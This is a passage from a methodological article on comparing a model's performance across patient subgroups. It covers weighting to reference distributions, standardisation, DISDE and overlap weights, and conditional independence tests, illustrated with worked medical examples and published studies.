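Now suppose the model is right about only 60% of group b's hard scans, and nothing else changes. Group b's ordinary accuracy falls to 74%. Three quarters of all hard scans come from group b, so accuracy on hard scans in the whole population falls to 62.5%, and M_b falls to 75.5% (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 62.5%). T_b is therefore −1.5 points. That looks small for a model that is ten points worse on most of group b's scans, and the reason is that group b's own errors have lowered M_b. In general, T_a is the sum over v of

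When we weight the population to match subgroup a's distribution of V, each value v contributes the following amount to the difference between subgroup a's average performance and the weighted population's: P(V = v | A = a) × [1 − P(A = a | V = v)] × (subgroup a's performance at v − everyone else's performance at v).

For hard scans this is 0.6 × 1/4 × (−10 points), or −1.5 points, and for easy scans it is zero. If a subgroup makes up most of the population, the middle factor is close to zero, and T_a can be tiny even when the model treats similar patients very differently. T_a therefore does not measure the size of the difference between similar patients.

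### Metrics that are not simple averages

Accuracy, log loss and net benefit are averages over people, so the weights apply directly. Net benefit counts each true positive as a gain and each false positive as a loss at a fixed exchange rate. Sensitivity and precision are ratios, and AUC is an average over pairs of people. Pfohl and colleagues define T_a for metrics that are averages over people, but they also weight sensitivity, precision and AUC in their experiments.

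For a ratio, the evaluator weights the numerator and the denominator separately. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) estimates sensitivity this way, combining several studies to learn how a model would perform in a target population. Weighted sensitivity is the total weight of the patients with the disease whom the model flags, divided by the total weight of all patients with the disease.

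In the pneumonia example, the control variable is blood oxygen. Of the 700 patients with low oxygen, 200 belong to group 2, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 2/7 for group 2. Of the 1,300 patients with normal oxygen, 800 belong to group 2, so each of the 1,300 gets a weight of 8/13.

| Patients in both groups | With pneumonia | Flagged, with pneumonia | Flagged, without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
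| Low oxygen | 280 × 2/7 = 80 | 252 × 2/7 = 72 | 84 × 2/7 = 24 |
| Normal oxygen | 130 × 8/13 = 80 | 78 × 8/13 = 48 | 117 × 8/13 = 72 |
| Weighted total | 160 | 120 | 96 |

The weighted sensitivity is 120/160, or 75%, and the weighted precision is 120/216, or 55.6%. Without weights, the figures for all 2,000 patients are 80.5% and 62.1%. The weighted figures equal group 2's ordinary scores, so T is zero for both metrics.

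Sensitivity concerns only patients with pneumonia, so an average of the sensitivities at each oxygen level, 90% and 60%, should use the shares of group 2's pneumonia patients at each level, not the shares of all its patients. Only a fifth of group 2's patients have low oxygen, but half of its pneumonia patients do. Using the shares of all patients gives 66% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%), which does not measure sensitivity.

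For the same reason, the simple formula for T_a no longer holds exactly. When the model performs equally well in both groups at every value of V, T_a is zero for accuracy but not necessarily for sensitivity. Suppose that only 20% of group 2's low-oxygen patients have pneumonia, instead of 40%, and that the model still catches 90% of pneumonia cases with low oxygen and 60% of those with normal oxygen in both groups. Group 2's sensitivity is now 70% (84 of 120 cases), but the weighted sensitivity is 73.8%. T is therefore −3.8 points, even though the model is equally sensitive in both groups at each oxygen level. The groups differ in their risk of pneumonia at a given oxygen level, and the weights don't correct for this because they don't depend on the diagnosis.

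The problem doesn't arise if {R, Y} is independent of A given V, because the weighted numerator and denominator then both match the subgroup's. An evaluator who wants to compare sensitivity alone can also avoid it by computing the membership probabilities only among pneumonia patients. In the altered example, this changes the weights to 1/6 for low oxygen and 8/13 for normal oxygen, so the weighted sensitivity becomes 70% and T returns to zero.

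For AUC, Steingrimsson and colleagues weight each pair of patients, one with the disease and one without it, by the product of the two patients' weights. For example, a pneumonia patient with low oxygen and a healthy patient with normal oxygen have a pair weight of 2/7 × 8/13, or about 0.18. The weighted AUC is the total weight of the pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score, divided by the total weight of all pairs.

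Many of these pairs combine patients with different values of V, so a weighted AUC is not an average of the AUCs at each value. For example, a crude model might score patients only by whether their oxygen is low. Among patients with the same oxygen level, all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5 if a tie counts as half. But in group 2 as a whole the AUC is 0.68, because sick patients have low oxygen more often than healthy ones. Weighting the population to match group 2 also gives 0.68. The weights change the proportion of patients at each oxygen level, but oxygen still helps distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

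*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposes a measure that removes a covariate's contribution to a marker's measured accuracy. Its example is PSA, a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer. Men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels, so part of the marker's accuracy on an ordinary ROC curve comes from its association with age. The covariate-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold at each age, chosen so that the same share of healthy men of that age test positive. It then records the share of men with cancer who exceed the threshold for their age, which is the average of the age-specific sensitivities over the ages of the men with cancer. This measure is probably better for judging how well a score separates patients of the same age,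 whereas the weighted AUC describes how well the score would work in a population with a particular mix of ages.

### Standardisation and its descendants

Statisticians have compared groups with different compositions in this way since the 1840s. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its history with a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by the average age at which people died. In January 1844 an actuary named Neison replied that no two districts had the same age structure. He calculated what each district's average age at death would have been with London's age structure, a method now called direct standardisation. He also suggested the reverse, applying one set of death rates to the age structures of different populations, now called indirect standardisation.

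M_a is both the population's performance directly standardised to subgroup a's distribution of V and the "expected" figure of indirect standardisation. T_a is the observed figure minus the expected one. In 1851 Neison compared observed and expected deaths among heavy drinkers and found 357 deaths, against 110 expected from the general population's death rates.

Two warnings from the older literature also apply here. In 1934 the statistician Udny Yule objected that indirectly standardised figures for different groups are not comparable with each other, because each group has its own age structure as the standard. Values of T_a for different subgroups have the same weakness, so ranking subgroups by them can mislead. The second warning is that adding a control variable can reverse a conclusion. When the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard examined the deaths of 341 Danish doctors in 1882,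 national death rates by age implied 301 deaths, so doctors appeared unhealthy, but rates by age and type of district implied 392, so they appeared healthy.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two groups' rates into a part due to different rates at the same age and a part due to different age structures. She treated the groups symmetrically by averaging their age structures in the first part and their rates in the second. In the altered scan example, where the model is right about 60% of group b's hard scans, the gap between the groups is 16 points. The first part is four points, which is the ten-point difference on hard scans multiplied by the average share of hard scans, 40%. The mix of scans accounts for the other twelve. The four points and the 1.5 points of T_b come from the same errors, but Kitagawa's method compares the groups with each other, while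 T_b compares group b with a population that includes it.

Standardisation became a method for weighting individuals when statisticians began to model the propensity score, the probability that a person receives a treatment. Keiding and Clayton show that standardising two groups to their combined population is the same as weighting each person by the inverse of the probability of being in their own group. This probability has the same mathematical form as a propensity score, with a subgroup in place of a treatment.

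Interpreting the result causally requires assumptions beyond the arithmetic. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) studied the wage gap between black and white men in a long-running American survey. It estimated that giving black men the same distribution of childhood socioeconomic status as white men would reduce the gap in log wages from 0.41 to 0.30. Reading this as the effect of an intervention requires assuming that nothing else confounded the relationship between childhood status and wages. M_a requires no such assumption because it doesn't estimate an effect.

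## Choosing the distribution on which groups are compared

In the altered scan example, T_b is −1.5 points, while the difference under Kitagawa's method is four points. Both figures are correct. The model is equally accurate on the two groups' easy scans but ten points less accurate on group b's hard scans (60% against 70%), so any single figure depends on the proportion of hard scans in the comparison.

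Let Δ(v) be the model's average performance in group b at V = v minus its average performance in group a at the same value. On a reference distribution Q, the difference between the groups is

Σ Δ(v) × Q(v).

If Δ(v) is the same at every value of V, all reference distributions give the same answer. The choice matters when Δ(v) varies, and matters more when the groups have very different distributions of V. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two conditions in studies of medical treatments. When two sets of weights give very different estimates, the paper advises researchers to consider how little the groups overlap and which population is most relevant.

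### Weights for each reference distribution

Pfohl and colleagues mainly map the population to a subgroup, which gives M_a and T_a, but they also describe several alternatives.

An evaluator can map a subgroup to the population by weighting each of its members by 1 / P(A = a | V). Members get more weight if people with the same V usually belong to a different subgroup. In the example, group b's 200 easy scans get a weight of 3 and its 300 hard scans get a weight of 4/3, so the weighted counts are 600 and 400, as in the whole population. Group b's weighted accuracy is 81%, one point below the population's ordinary accuracy of 82%. But the population includes group b, so this partly compares group b with itself. Mapping group a to the population too gives it an accuracy of 85%, four points above group b's.

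An evaluator can also reweight one subgroup to match another. To give group b the same mix of scans as group a, the evaluator weights each member of group b by P(A = a | V) / P(A = b | V), which is 2 for easy scans and 1/3 for hard ones. Group b's accuracy is then 88%, two points below group a's unweighted 90%. Reweighting group a to match group b's mix instead lowers group a's accuracy to 80%, six points above group b's unweighted 74%.

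These weights are all divided by a membership probability, so they can become extreme when that probability is close to zero. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to map the population to the subgroup, partly because the weights for that mapping never exceed 1.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by mapping both groups to a shared distribution. If p(v) and q(v) are the shares of groups a and b with the value v, the shared distribution is

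s(v) ∝ p(v) × q(v) / [p(v) + q(v)].

This is zero for any value that one of the groups lacks, and close to the smaller share when the two shares are very unequal. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for easy scans and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for hard scans. Dividing each by their sum gives a shared distribution of 64% easy and 36% hard scans. On this mix, the model's accuracy is 86.0% in group a and 82.4% in group b.

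To obtain this mix, the evaluator weights members of group a by q / (p + q) and members of group b by p / (p + q). In an even mixture of the two groups, each weight is the probability that a person with that value of V comes from the other group.

| Comparison | Share of hard scans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group b minus the population mapped to group b (T_b) | 60% | −1.5 |
| Group b mapped to the population, minus the population | 40% | −1.0 |
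| Group b minus group a, both mapped to the population | 40% | −4.0 |
| Group b minus group a, on group b's mix | 60% | −6.0 |
| Group b minus group a, on group a's mix | 20% | −2.0 |
| Group b minus group a, on the shared distribution | 36% | −3.6 |

Cai and colleagues also consider a shared distribution proportional to the smaller of p(v) and q(v), which would make a third of the scans hard and give a difference of −3.3 points. Another definition keeps only the values of V for which the smaller share is at least some fraction ε of the larger, and combines the groups evenly over those values. With ε = 0.3, this keeps all the scans and gives −4.0 points. With ε = 0.4, it drops the hard scans, whose shares are 20% and 60%, and the difference is zero. Cai and colleagues consider this version difficult to use because ε is arbitrary. In their own work, the qualitative conclusions were not very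 sensitive to the choice of shared distribution, but the result is unusually sensitive to that choice when the control variable has only two values, as it does here.

### The DISDE decomposition

Cai and colleagues developed the shared distribution as part of a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. They wanted to explain why a model performs worse after deployment than on its training data, as when a model that predicts employment moves from one American state to another. The same arithmetic applies to two subgroups. It splits the performance gap into three terms:

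performance in b − performance in a =
(a on the shared distribution − a on its own mix)
\+ (b on the shared distribution − a on the shared distribution)
\+ (b on its own mix − b on the shared distribution).

In the scan example, group a's accuracy is 90% on its own mix and 86.0% on the shared distribution, while group b's is 82.4% on the shared distribution and 74% on its own mix. The 16-point drop from 90% to 74% therefore consists of 4.0 points from moving group a to the shared distribution, 3.6 points between the groups on that distribution, and 8.4 points from moving group b from the shared distribution to its own mix.

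The −4.0 points arise because hard scans are more common in the shared distribution than in group a. When this term is large in a deployment problem, Cai and colleagues suggest retraining on existing data, reweighted to resemble the target population. The −3.6 points are the difference between the groups on the same mix of scans. If V contains the model's inputs, a large middle term suggests that the relationship between the inputs and the label differs between the groups. The developer might then add an input that accounts for the difference, or collect new labelled data. The −8.4 points arise because hard scans are more common in group b than in the shared distribution. When this term is large, the developer might collect more examples of cases that are common in group b and rare in group a.

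One mix term uses the model's performance in group a, and the other uses its performance in group b. The choice of shared distribution affects how much of the gap falls under each term, so the division between them is less informative than it looks. Cai and colleagues say it can help to treat the two terms as qualitatively similar.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Calculate the average performance in each group.
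2. Calculate α, group b's share of the combined data.
3. Train a classifier to estimate π(v), the probability that a person with V = v belongs to group b.
4. Give each member of group a the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)], and each member of group b the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
5. Calculate the weighted average performance in each group, dividing by the sum of its weights.
6. Subtract neighbouring figures in the sequence to get the three terms.

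The denominator in step 4 corrects for unequal group sizes. Suppose the data contain 900 patients from group a and 100 from group b, with the same mix of scans within each group as before. In group a, each of the 720 easy scans then gets a weight of 0.37, and each of the 180 hard scans gets 0.83. The weighted mix is still 64% easy and 36% hard, so the three terms are unchanged.

### Why T_a is smaller than the difference between groups

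*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) defines simpler weights that omit this correction. Each person's weight is the probability of belonging to the other group. If e(v) is the probability of belonging to the subgroup of interest, its members get the weight 1 − e(v) and everyone else gets e(v). These overlap weights give both groups a distribution proportional to P(v) × e(v) × [1 − e(v)]. Relative to the population, this distribution gives the most emphasis to people who are about equally likely to belong to either group.

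Li and colleagues show that, if outcomes are equally variable in both groups, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the groups. If the probabilities come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same average of every variable in the regression, even in a small sample. Equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions, so they recommend adding terms such as squares and interactions to the regression.

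When the two groups are equally large, overlap weighting uses the same distribution as Cai and colleagues. Otherwise, it moves towards the smaller group's mix. If group b makes up 10% of the patients, 54% of the overlap-weighted scans are hard and the difference is −5.4 points. If group b makes up 90%, only 23% are hard and the difference is −2.3 points. Their shared distribution gives −3.6 points in both cases.

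Overlap weighting also explains the size of T_a. The following result comes directly from the definitions and holds for metrics that are simple averages, such as accuracy and log loss. If D(v) is subgroup a's performance at v minus everyone else's, the earlier formula for T_a becomes

T_a = Σ P(v | A = a) × [1 − e(v)] × D(v).

The factor 1 − e(v) arises because the population's performance at v includes subgroup a's own, with a weight of e(v).

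The product P(v | A = a) × [1 − e(v)] is proportional to the overlap distribution, because P(v | A = a) is proportional to P(v) × e(v). Dividing the sum by the total of these products would turn it into a weighted average of D(v). Therefore,

T_a = (overlap-weighted difference between subgroup a and everyone else) × (average of 1 − e(V) within subgroup a).

For group b, 1 − e is 2/3 for easy scans and 1/4 for hard ones. Its average within the group is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 5/12, and −3.6 × 5/12 gives the −1.5 points of T_b. Dividing T_b by 5/12 therefore recovers the difference between the groups.

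The average of 1 − e(V) is always below 1, and it is smaller for larger subgroups. If group b makes up 10% of the patients, the average is 0.83 and T_b is −4.5 points. If it makes up 90%, the average is 0.09 and T_b is −0.2 points, although the model is still ten points worse on group b's hard scans. With only two groups, the values of T always have opposite signs, and the smaller group's value is larger in magnitude. When group b makes up 10%, for example, T_a is only +0.5 points.

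### How the choice can reverse a conclusion

Now suppose the model is right about 90% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones in group a, and about 94.5% and 62% in group b. The groups are equally large and have the same mixes of easy and hard scans as before. Group b's ordinary accuracy is 75%, 11 points below group a's. The model is 4.5 points more accurate for group b than for group a on easy scans, and eight points less accurate on hard ones.

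The model is 3.0 points worse for group b on group b's mix of scans (0.4 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 8), but 2.0 points better for group b on group a's mix (0.8 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 8). On the shared distribution, the difference is exactly zero, so DISDE attributes the whole 11-point gap to the mix of scans. The model still performs differently across the groups on both kinds of scan, so this result would be a poor reason to stop investigating.

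T_b is also zero in this case, but only because the groups are equally large. T_b would be −1.9 points if group b made up 10% of the patients and +0.2 points if it made up 90%. The sign can therefore change when the evaluator recruits the groups in different proportions, even if the model and the mix of patients within each group stay the same.

A reversal like this requires Δ(v) to be positive at some values of V and negative at others. If the model performs worse for group b at every value, it also performs worse for group b on any reference distribution. In this example, it performs worse for group b whenever hard scans make up more than 36% of the reference distribution. When there are only a few broad categories, an evaluator can report the difference in each one, which is more informative than any of the averages. Reporting every difference becomes impractical with many control variables,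 but comparing the results on each group's own mix can still reveal a problem.

Estimates can also differ widely between reference distributions in real data. Li and colleagues compared medical spending by White and Hispanic adults in a 2009 American survey, adjusting for 29 variables on health and demographics. Before adjustment, White adults spent $2,563 more on average. The difference was $1,292 with overlap weights, $512 with both groups weighted to match the combined population, and $51 with Hispanic adults weighted to match White adults. The standard error was $508 for the last estimate and $161 for the overlap-weighted one, so some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

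Poor balance can also cause disagreement between estimates. Using the same survey, *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* (Li and Li, 2022) estimated that White adults spent $1,227 more than Asian adults with overlap weights, and $2,167 more when both groups were weighted to match the combined population. The combined-population weights left large differences in some of the health variables, so Li and Li think that estimate is probably biased. A further adjustment, which restored the groups' original differences in socioeconomic status, changed the estimates to +$1,063 and −$933, respectively. The negative estimate had a standard error of almost $2,000, so it is not good evidence of a real reversal. Before interpreting such a disagreement as a difference between populations, an evaluator should check that each set of weights gives the groups similar distributions of V.

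### The same problem in research on wage gaps

Economists face this choice when they study why two groups earn different wages. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately proposed fitting a linear regression to each group and dividing the wage gap into a part that comes from differences in characteristics, such as education, and a part that comes from differences in how wages relate to those characteristics. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's 1955 method is a special case with a binary outcome, categorical characteristics and ordinary least squares regressions. Neither Oaxaca nor Blinder knew of her work, but many recent papers call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

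Her special case includes the scan example, where the outcome is whether the model is correct and the characteristic is whether a scan is easy or hard. The researcher must choose a reference group and use its accuracy rates to calculate how much the difference in mix matters. With group a as the reference in the reversal example, the difference in mix accounts for −8 of the −11 points, and the difference in performance on group b's mix accounts for the other −3. With group b as the reference, the difference in mix accounts for −13 points, and the difference in performance on group a's mix is +2. Using one group's accuracy rates as the reference therefore means comparing performance on the other group's mix, and it is easy to confuse the two groups.

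*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) examines how often the choice of reference group reverses a conclusion. It compares deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset of 3,429 intensive care patients. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. More flexible models therefore don't solve the problem, and may make it worse.

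Many of these reversals could be noise. The reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two of the 27 subsets and 19 of the 76, even though the test required just one of the two conflicting estimates to differ significantly from zero. The subsets also overlapped, and 100 of them were random samples of the same patients. In one subset, made up of patients with moderately raised heart rates, differences in characteristics added 2.1 percentage points to men's mortality relative to women's when women were the reference. With men as the reference, they subtracted 0.7 points, but that estimate did not differ significantly from zero. The estimates conflicted because several characteristics, including heart rate, predicted higher mortality among women and lower mortality among men.

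Quintero and colleagues also proved that reversals can occur even with unlimited data and a correct linear model. If every combination of regression coefficients within a symmetric range were equally likely, the part due to characteristics would change sign half the time. Real coefficients are probably more alike across groups than this assumes. With linear regression, the part due to characteristics changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

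Averaging the two answers, as Kitagawa did, removes the need to choose a reference group. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends this average to any predictive model and justifies it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its contributors. In the reversal example, the average is −0.5 points, halfway between −3.0 and +2.0. Quintero and colleagues object that such an average could come from two small effects or two large ones with opposite signs, and they recommend always reporting both results. This seems the better policy for subgroup evaluations, because a disagreement between the two results shows that the model's relative performance depends on the type of case.

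Dividing the effect of the mix among several variables requires further choices. To estimate the contribution of age alone, for example, a researcher must construct hypothetical patients with one group's ages and the other group's remaining characteristics. Koh points out that the two groups' data do not determine how to combine these characteristics. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows a more basic problem: two popular techniques can report a difference in how an outcome depends on a variable even when that relationship is the same in both populations. Treating all the control variables as a single V avoids both problems, but it can't show which variable matters most.

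### Which question each choice answers

A hospital that mainly wants to improve care for group b should compare the groups on group b's mix of easy and hard scans. In the altered scan example, where the model is 60% accurate on group b's hard scans, group b's overall accuracy would rise from 74% to 80% if the model performed as well on its scans as on similar scans from group a. Those six points are the part of the 16-point gap that better performance on comparable cases could remove. Group a's mix is more useful to a clinic where patients from both groups mostly have easy scans. If the clinic's mix matches group a's, it should expect a difference of about two points between the groups.

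The combined population is a natural reference for a health system that serves both groups and wants one figure for each. Mapping every subgroup to the same population also lets the evaluator rank them, which is not safe with T_a. However, the makeup of the combined population depends on how many people from each group are in the data. If the system's patients have a different mix, the evaluator can use that mix as the reference, provided the data include enough patients of each kind from both groups.

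The shared distribution is best for checking whether the model performs differently on the kinds of people who are common in both groups. When the groups overlap poorly, it usually gives more precise estimates than the other direct comparisons, but it may not describe the patients of any real hospital. Cai and colleagues call it a fictitious quantity, introduced to help interpret a gap. Li and colleagues defend overlap weighting more strongly. In their spending data, White adults were more often very heavy than Asian adults, so giving Asian adults the White adults' distribution of body mass index would create an unrealistic population. They think it makes more sense to study disparities among people whose characteristics are common in both groups. But this comparison gives little weight to patients who are common only in group b, so it would largely miss a severe failure of the model on those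 patients.

When more than two subgroups are compared in pairs, each pair has its own shared distribution, so the results for different pairs are not directly comparable. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (2018) extends overlap weights to several groups and applies them to medical spending by White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. As Lu and colleagues explain, each person's weight is the harmonic mean of the membership probabilities for all the groups, divided by the probability for the person's own group. This puts every subgroup on one distribution, but patients of a kind that is very rare in even one subgroup count for little in all of them.

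T_a is useful for checking many subgroups at once, because it needs only one set of bounded weights per subgroup and compares every subgroup with the same population. When T_a is clearly different from zero, the evaluator should then compare the subgroup directly with everyone else, first on the subgroup's mix of cases and then on everyone else's. If the results have opposite signs, the evaluator should report both and look for the kinds of cases on which the model does better and worse.

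## Reading the weighted comparison as a conditional independence test

In the scan example, T_b was zero when the model was equally accurate on similar scans from both groups, and −1.5 points when it did worse on group b's hard scans. Pfohl and colleagues use T_a to test the hypothesis {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, which means that among people with the same value of V, scores and labels have the same joint distribution in every subgroup. They reject the hypothesis if T_a differs from zero by more than chance can explain.

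### Why a non-zero T_a refutes independence

Weighting the population to match subgroup a gives scores and labels the joint distribution

Σ P(R, Y | V = v) × P(V = v | A = a),

while their actual joint distribution in subgroup a is

Σ P(R, Y | V = v, A = a) × P(V = v | A = a).

The two sums differ only in their first factor. If {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, then P(R, Y | V = v, A = a) equals P(R, Y | V = v) for every v that occurs in the subgroup, so the two distributions are identical. Any metric that depends only on scores and labels then has the same value under both, so T_a is zero. A non-zero T_a for even one such metric therefore refutes conditional independence.

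This proof covers sensitivity, precision and AUC as well as simple averages such as accuracy, because all of them depend only on the joint distribution of R and Y. It does not cover a metric that uses other information. For example, if a hospital's metric penalizes a missed pneumonia more in older patients, T_a can be non-zero under the hypothesis unless V includes age.

### What each choice of V tests

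The hypothesis often simplifies, because anything that V determines can't vary once V is known and so drops out.

With no control variable, everyone gets the same weight. M_a is then the population's ordinary performance, and the hypothesis is {R, Y} ⊥ A. This is the ordinary disaggregated evaluation, except that it compares each subgroup with the population. The hypothesis is false whenever prevalence differs between the groups, so refuting it is rarely informative.

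When V is X and the model is subgroup-agnostic, X determines the score, so the hypothesis reduces to Y ⊥ A | X, which concerns the patients and doesn't involve the model. The hypothesis is the same for good and bad models, although the test may detect a violation more easily with some models than with others. The hypothesis is false in the flu example, where 47% of office workers with a fever have flu, compared with 77% of teachers. If the two groups are the same size, T_a for precision is −19.6 points for office workers and +10.8 points for teachers.

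For accuracy, T_a is only −1.0 and +1.0 points. Because flu is more common among teachers, the model is right more often about teachers with a fever and less often about teachers without one, and these differences nearly cancel.

With a subgroup-aware model, the hypothesis holds only if both the risk and the model's scores are the same across groups at each X. A non-zero T_a does not show whether the risk, the scores or both differ.

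When V is Y, the label drops out of the condition and leaves R ⊥ A | Y, which is separation. In the pneumonia example, all patients with pneumonia get one weight and all patients without it get another, so the weights don't change sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Group 2's sensitivity is 5.5 points below the population's 80.5%, weighted or not. Accuracy and precision do change, because they depend on prevalence.

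When V is the score R, the condition reduces to Y ⊥ A | R, which is sufficiency, whatever inputs the model uses. The evaluator needs a metric that uses the label, because a metric determined by the score alone, such as the share of patients flagged, would automatically give a T_a of zero.

| V | Model | Hypothesis | What a non-zero T_a shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | {R, Y} ⊥ A | The joint distribution of scores and labels differs between groups |
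| X | Subgroup-agnostic | Y ⊥ A given X | People with the same covariates have different risks |
| X | Subgroup-aware | Y ⊥ A given X, and R ⊥ A given X | People with the same covariates have different risks, different scores or both |
| Y | Any | R ⊥ A given Y (separation) | People with the same label have different distributions of scores |
| R | Any | Y ⊥ A given R (sufficiency) | People with the same score have different risks |
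| Part of X, or other data | Any | {R, Y} ⊥ A given V | Scores, labels or the relationship between them differ at the same V |

The last row is probably the most common in practice and the hardest to interpret. Suppose V is blood oxygen alone and the model also uses age. T_a may be non-zero because one group's patients are older at the same oxygen level, even if the model performs equally well for patients who match on both.

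The tests can also rule out some of the causal graphs. With a subgroup-agnostic model and representative data, a clearly non-zero T_a rules out covariate shift if V is X, and label shift if V is Y.

### Why a zero does not establish independence

For metrics that are simple averages, T_a is closely related to a covariance. Let m be a person's contribution to the metric, let I be 1 for members of subgroup a and 0 for everyone else, and let e(V) be the membership probability. The covariance of m and I at a given V, averaged over the population, is

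E[cov(m, I | V)] = E[m × (I − e(V))] = P(A = a) × E[m | A = a] − E[m × e(V)].

The last term is P(A = a) × M_a, so

T_a = E[cov(m, I | V)] / P(A = a).

In the altered scan example, the covariance for group b is zero among easy scans and 3/4 × 1/4 × (−10 points), or −1.875 points, among hard ones. Hard scans make up 40% of the total, so the average covariance is −0.75 points, and dividing by 0.5 gives T_b = −1.5 points.

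In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) build a general test on this kind of average. They point out that the average is always zero under conditional independence but can also be zero without it, in which case the test has no power. This can happen when differences at some values of V cancel differences at others, as in the earlier case where the model was better for group b on easy scans and worse on hard ones. More data would not help, because the true average is zero.

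The comparison can also fail to detect a difference between the groups, depending on the metric. Suppose a model gives half of each group a score of 0.3 and the other half a score of 0.7. The actual risks at these scores are 20% and 60% in group 1, and 40% and 80% in group 2. If the groups are equally large, the model is calibrated overall, but the groups' risks differ by 20 points at both scores, which violates sufficiency. With V = R and a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 70% and log loss is 0.61 in both groups, so T_a is zero for both metrics. Precision is 60% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, so its T_a is −10 points for group 1 and +10 points for group 2.

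He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that establishing independence requires the average covariance to be zero for every function of each of the two variables and every weighting of the values of V. T_a checks only one function and one weighting. Adding metrics and reference distributions covers more functions and weightings, but finding zero for any finite number of them does not establish independence.

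### Chance, power and multiple tests

In a real sample, T_a is almost never exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how far chance alone could move it. If the membership probabilities are known exactly, the evaluator can use a conditional randomisation test, keeping every patient's V, score and label and using those probabilities to draw a new subgroup for each patient. In the scan example, an easy scan goes to group b with probability 1/3 and a hard one with probability 3/4. The redrawn data satisfy the hypothesis by construction, so repeating the draw many times gives the distribution of T_b under the hypothesis.

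With the 1,000 patients in the altered scan example, the redrawn values of T_b would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. About 17% of them would be at least as far from zero as the observed −1.5, so the test would not reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the model is ten points less accurate on group b's hard scans. The test would need about 4,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. A statistically insignificant T_a from a small evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model treats similar patients alike.

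Running many tests creates the opposite problem, which is false positives. An evaluator with five subgroups, three metrics and three control variables has 45 values of T_a. If every null hypothesis were true, about two of the 45 would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each would need a p-value below about 0.001. This is stricter than necessary here because the tests overlap. For a metric that is a simple average, such as accuracy, the values of T_a sum to zero when weighted by subgroup size, so with only two subgroups the first value determines the second.

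For a single V, all the metrics and subgroups test the same hypothesis, so the evaluator can combine them. Shah and Peters compute a standardised statistic for each pair of variables and take the largest in absolute value. They then compare it with the largest absolute value among simulated normal variables with the same correlations. Here, each pair would consist of a metric and a subgroup. The method works well when independence fails for only a few pairs. The evaluator should choose the metrics before seeing the results, since choosing the most striking one afterwards invalidates the p-value.

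### A weighted test for locating a shift

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use a similar test to find out how two datasets differ. They studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, counting a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on data from American clinics and by up to 12.86 points on data from Colombia.

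The method starts from a causal graph and tests each variable in turn. It weights both datasets so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in each, then compares the variable's weighted averages. Age and sex are treated as causes of skin conditions, so the test for eczema compares how common eczema is in the two datasets among patients of the same age and sex. Three of the 27 condition categories differed significantly between the American and Colombian data after a Bonferroni correction. The images also differed between the datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex, so the datasets differed in more than patient demographics.

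T_a compares a model's performance in a subgroup and in the whole population, whereas this test compares the data themselves in two separate places. It also weights each dataset by the inverse of a probability, and Schrouff and colleagues capped the weights at 10. In both cases, equal conditional distributions imply equal weighted averages, but equal averages don't imply equal distributions. To test the images, Schrouff and colleagues had to reduce each one to the output of a model that predicts the condition. They note that the test can't detect differences that such a summary leaves out. A performance metric has the same limitation, since it summarises scores and labels.

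They checked the test by comparing the American data with itself, where every significant result is a false positive. At the 5% level, the false positive rate ranged from 2% to 8.5% for the conditions and from 2% to 7% for the images. These rates are reassuring, but this was an easy case because the two samples came from the same population, so correct weights would be nearly equal for everyone. In a harder check, they removed some acne cases so that the remaining acne patients were about ten years older. The test detected the changes in age and in acne, and correctly found no change in the images.

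The number of significant results is a poor measure of how different two datasets are, because it also depends on their size. Three conditions differed significantly in the comparison with Colombia, and 25 did in the comparison with skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The mix of diseases at those clinics was clearly different, but their dataset also had 21,661 cases, compared with 1,843 from Colombia, so the test could detect much smaller differences. Schrouff and colleagues advise using the test to find potential problems, not to establish that a relationship is the same in both places.

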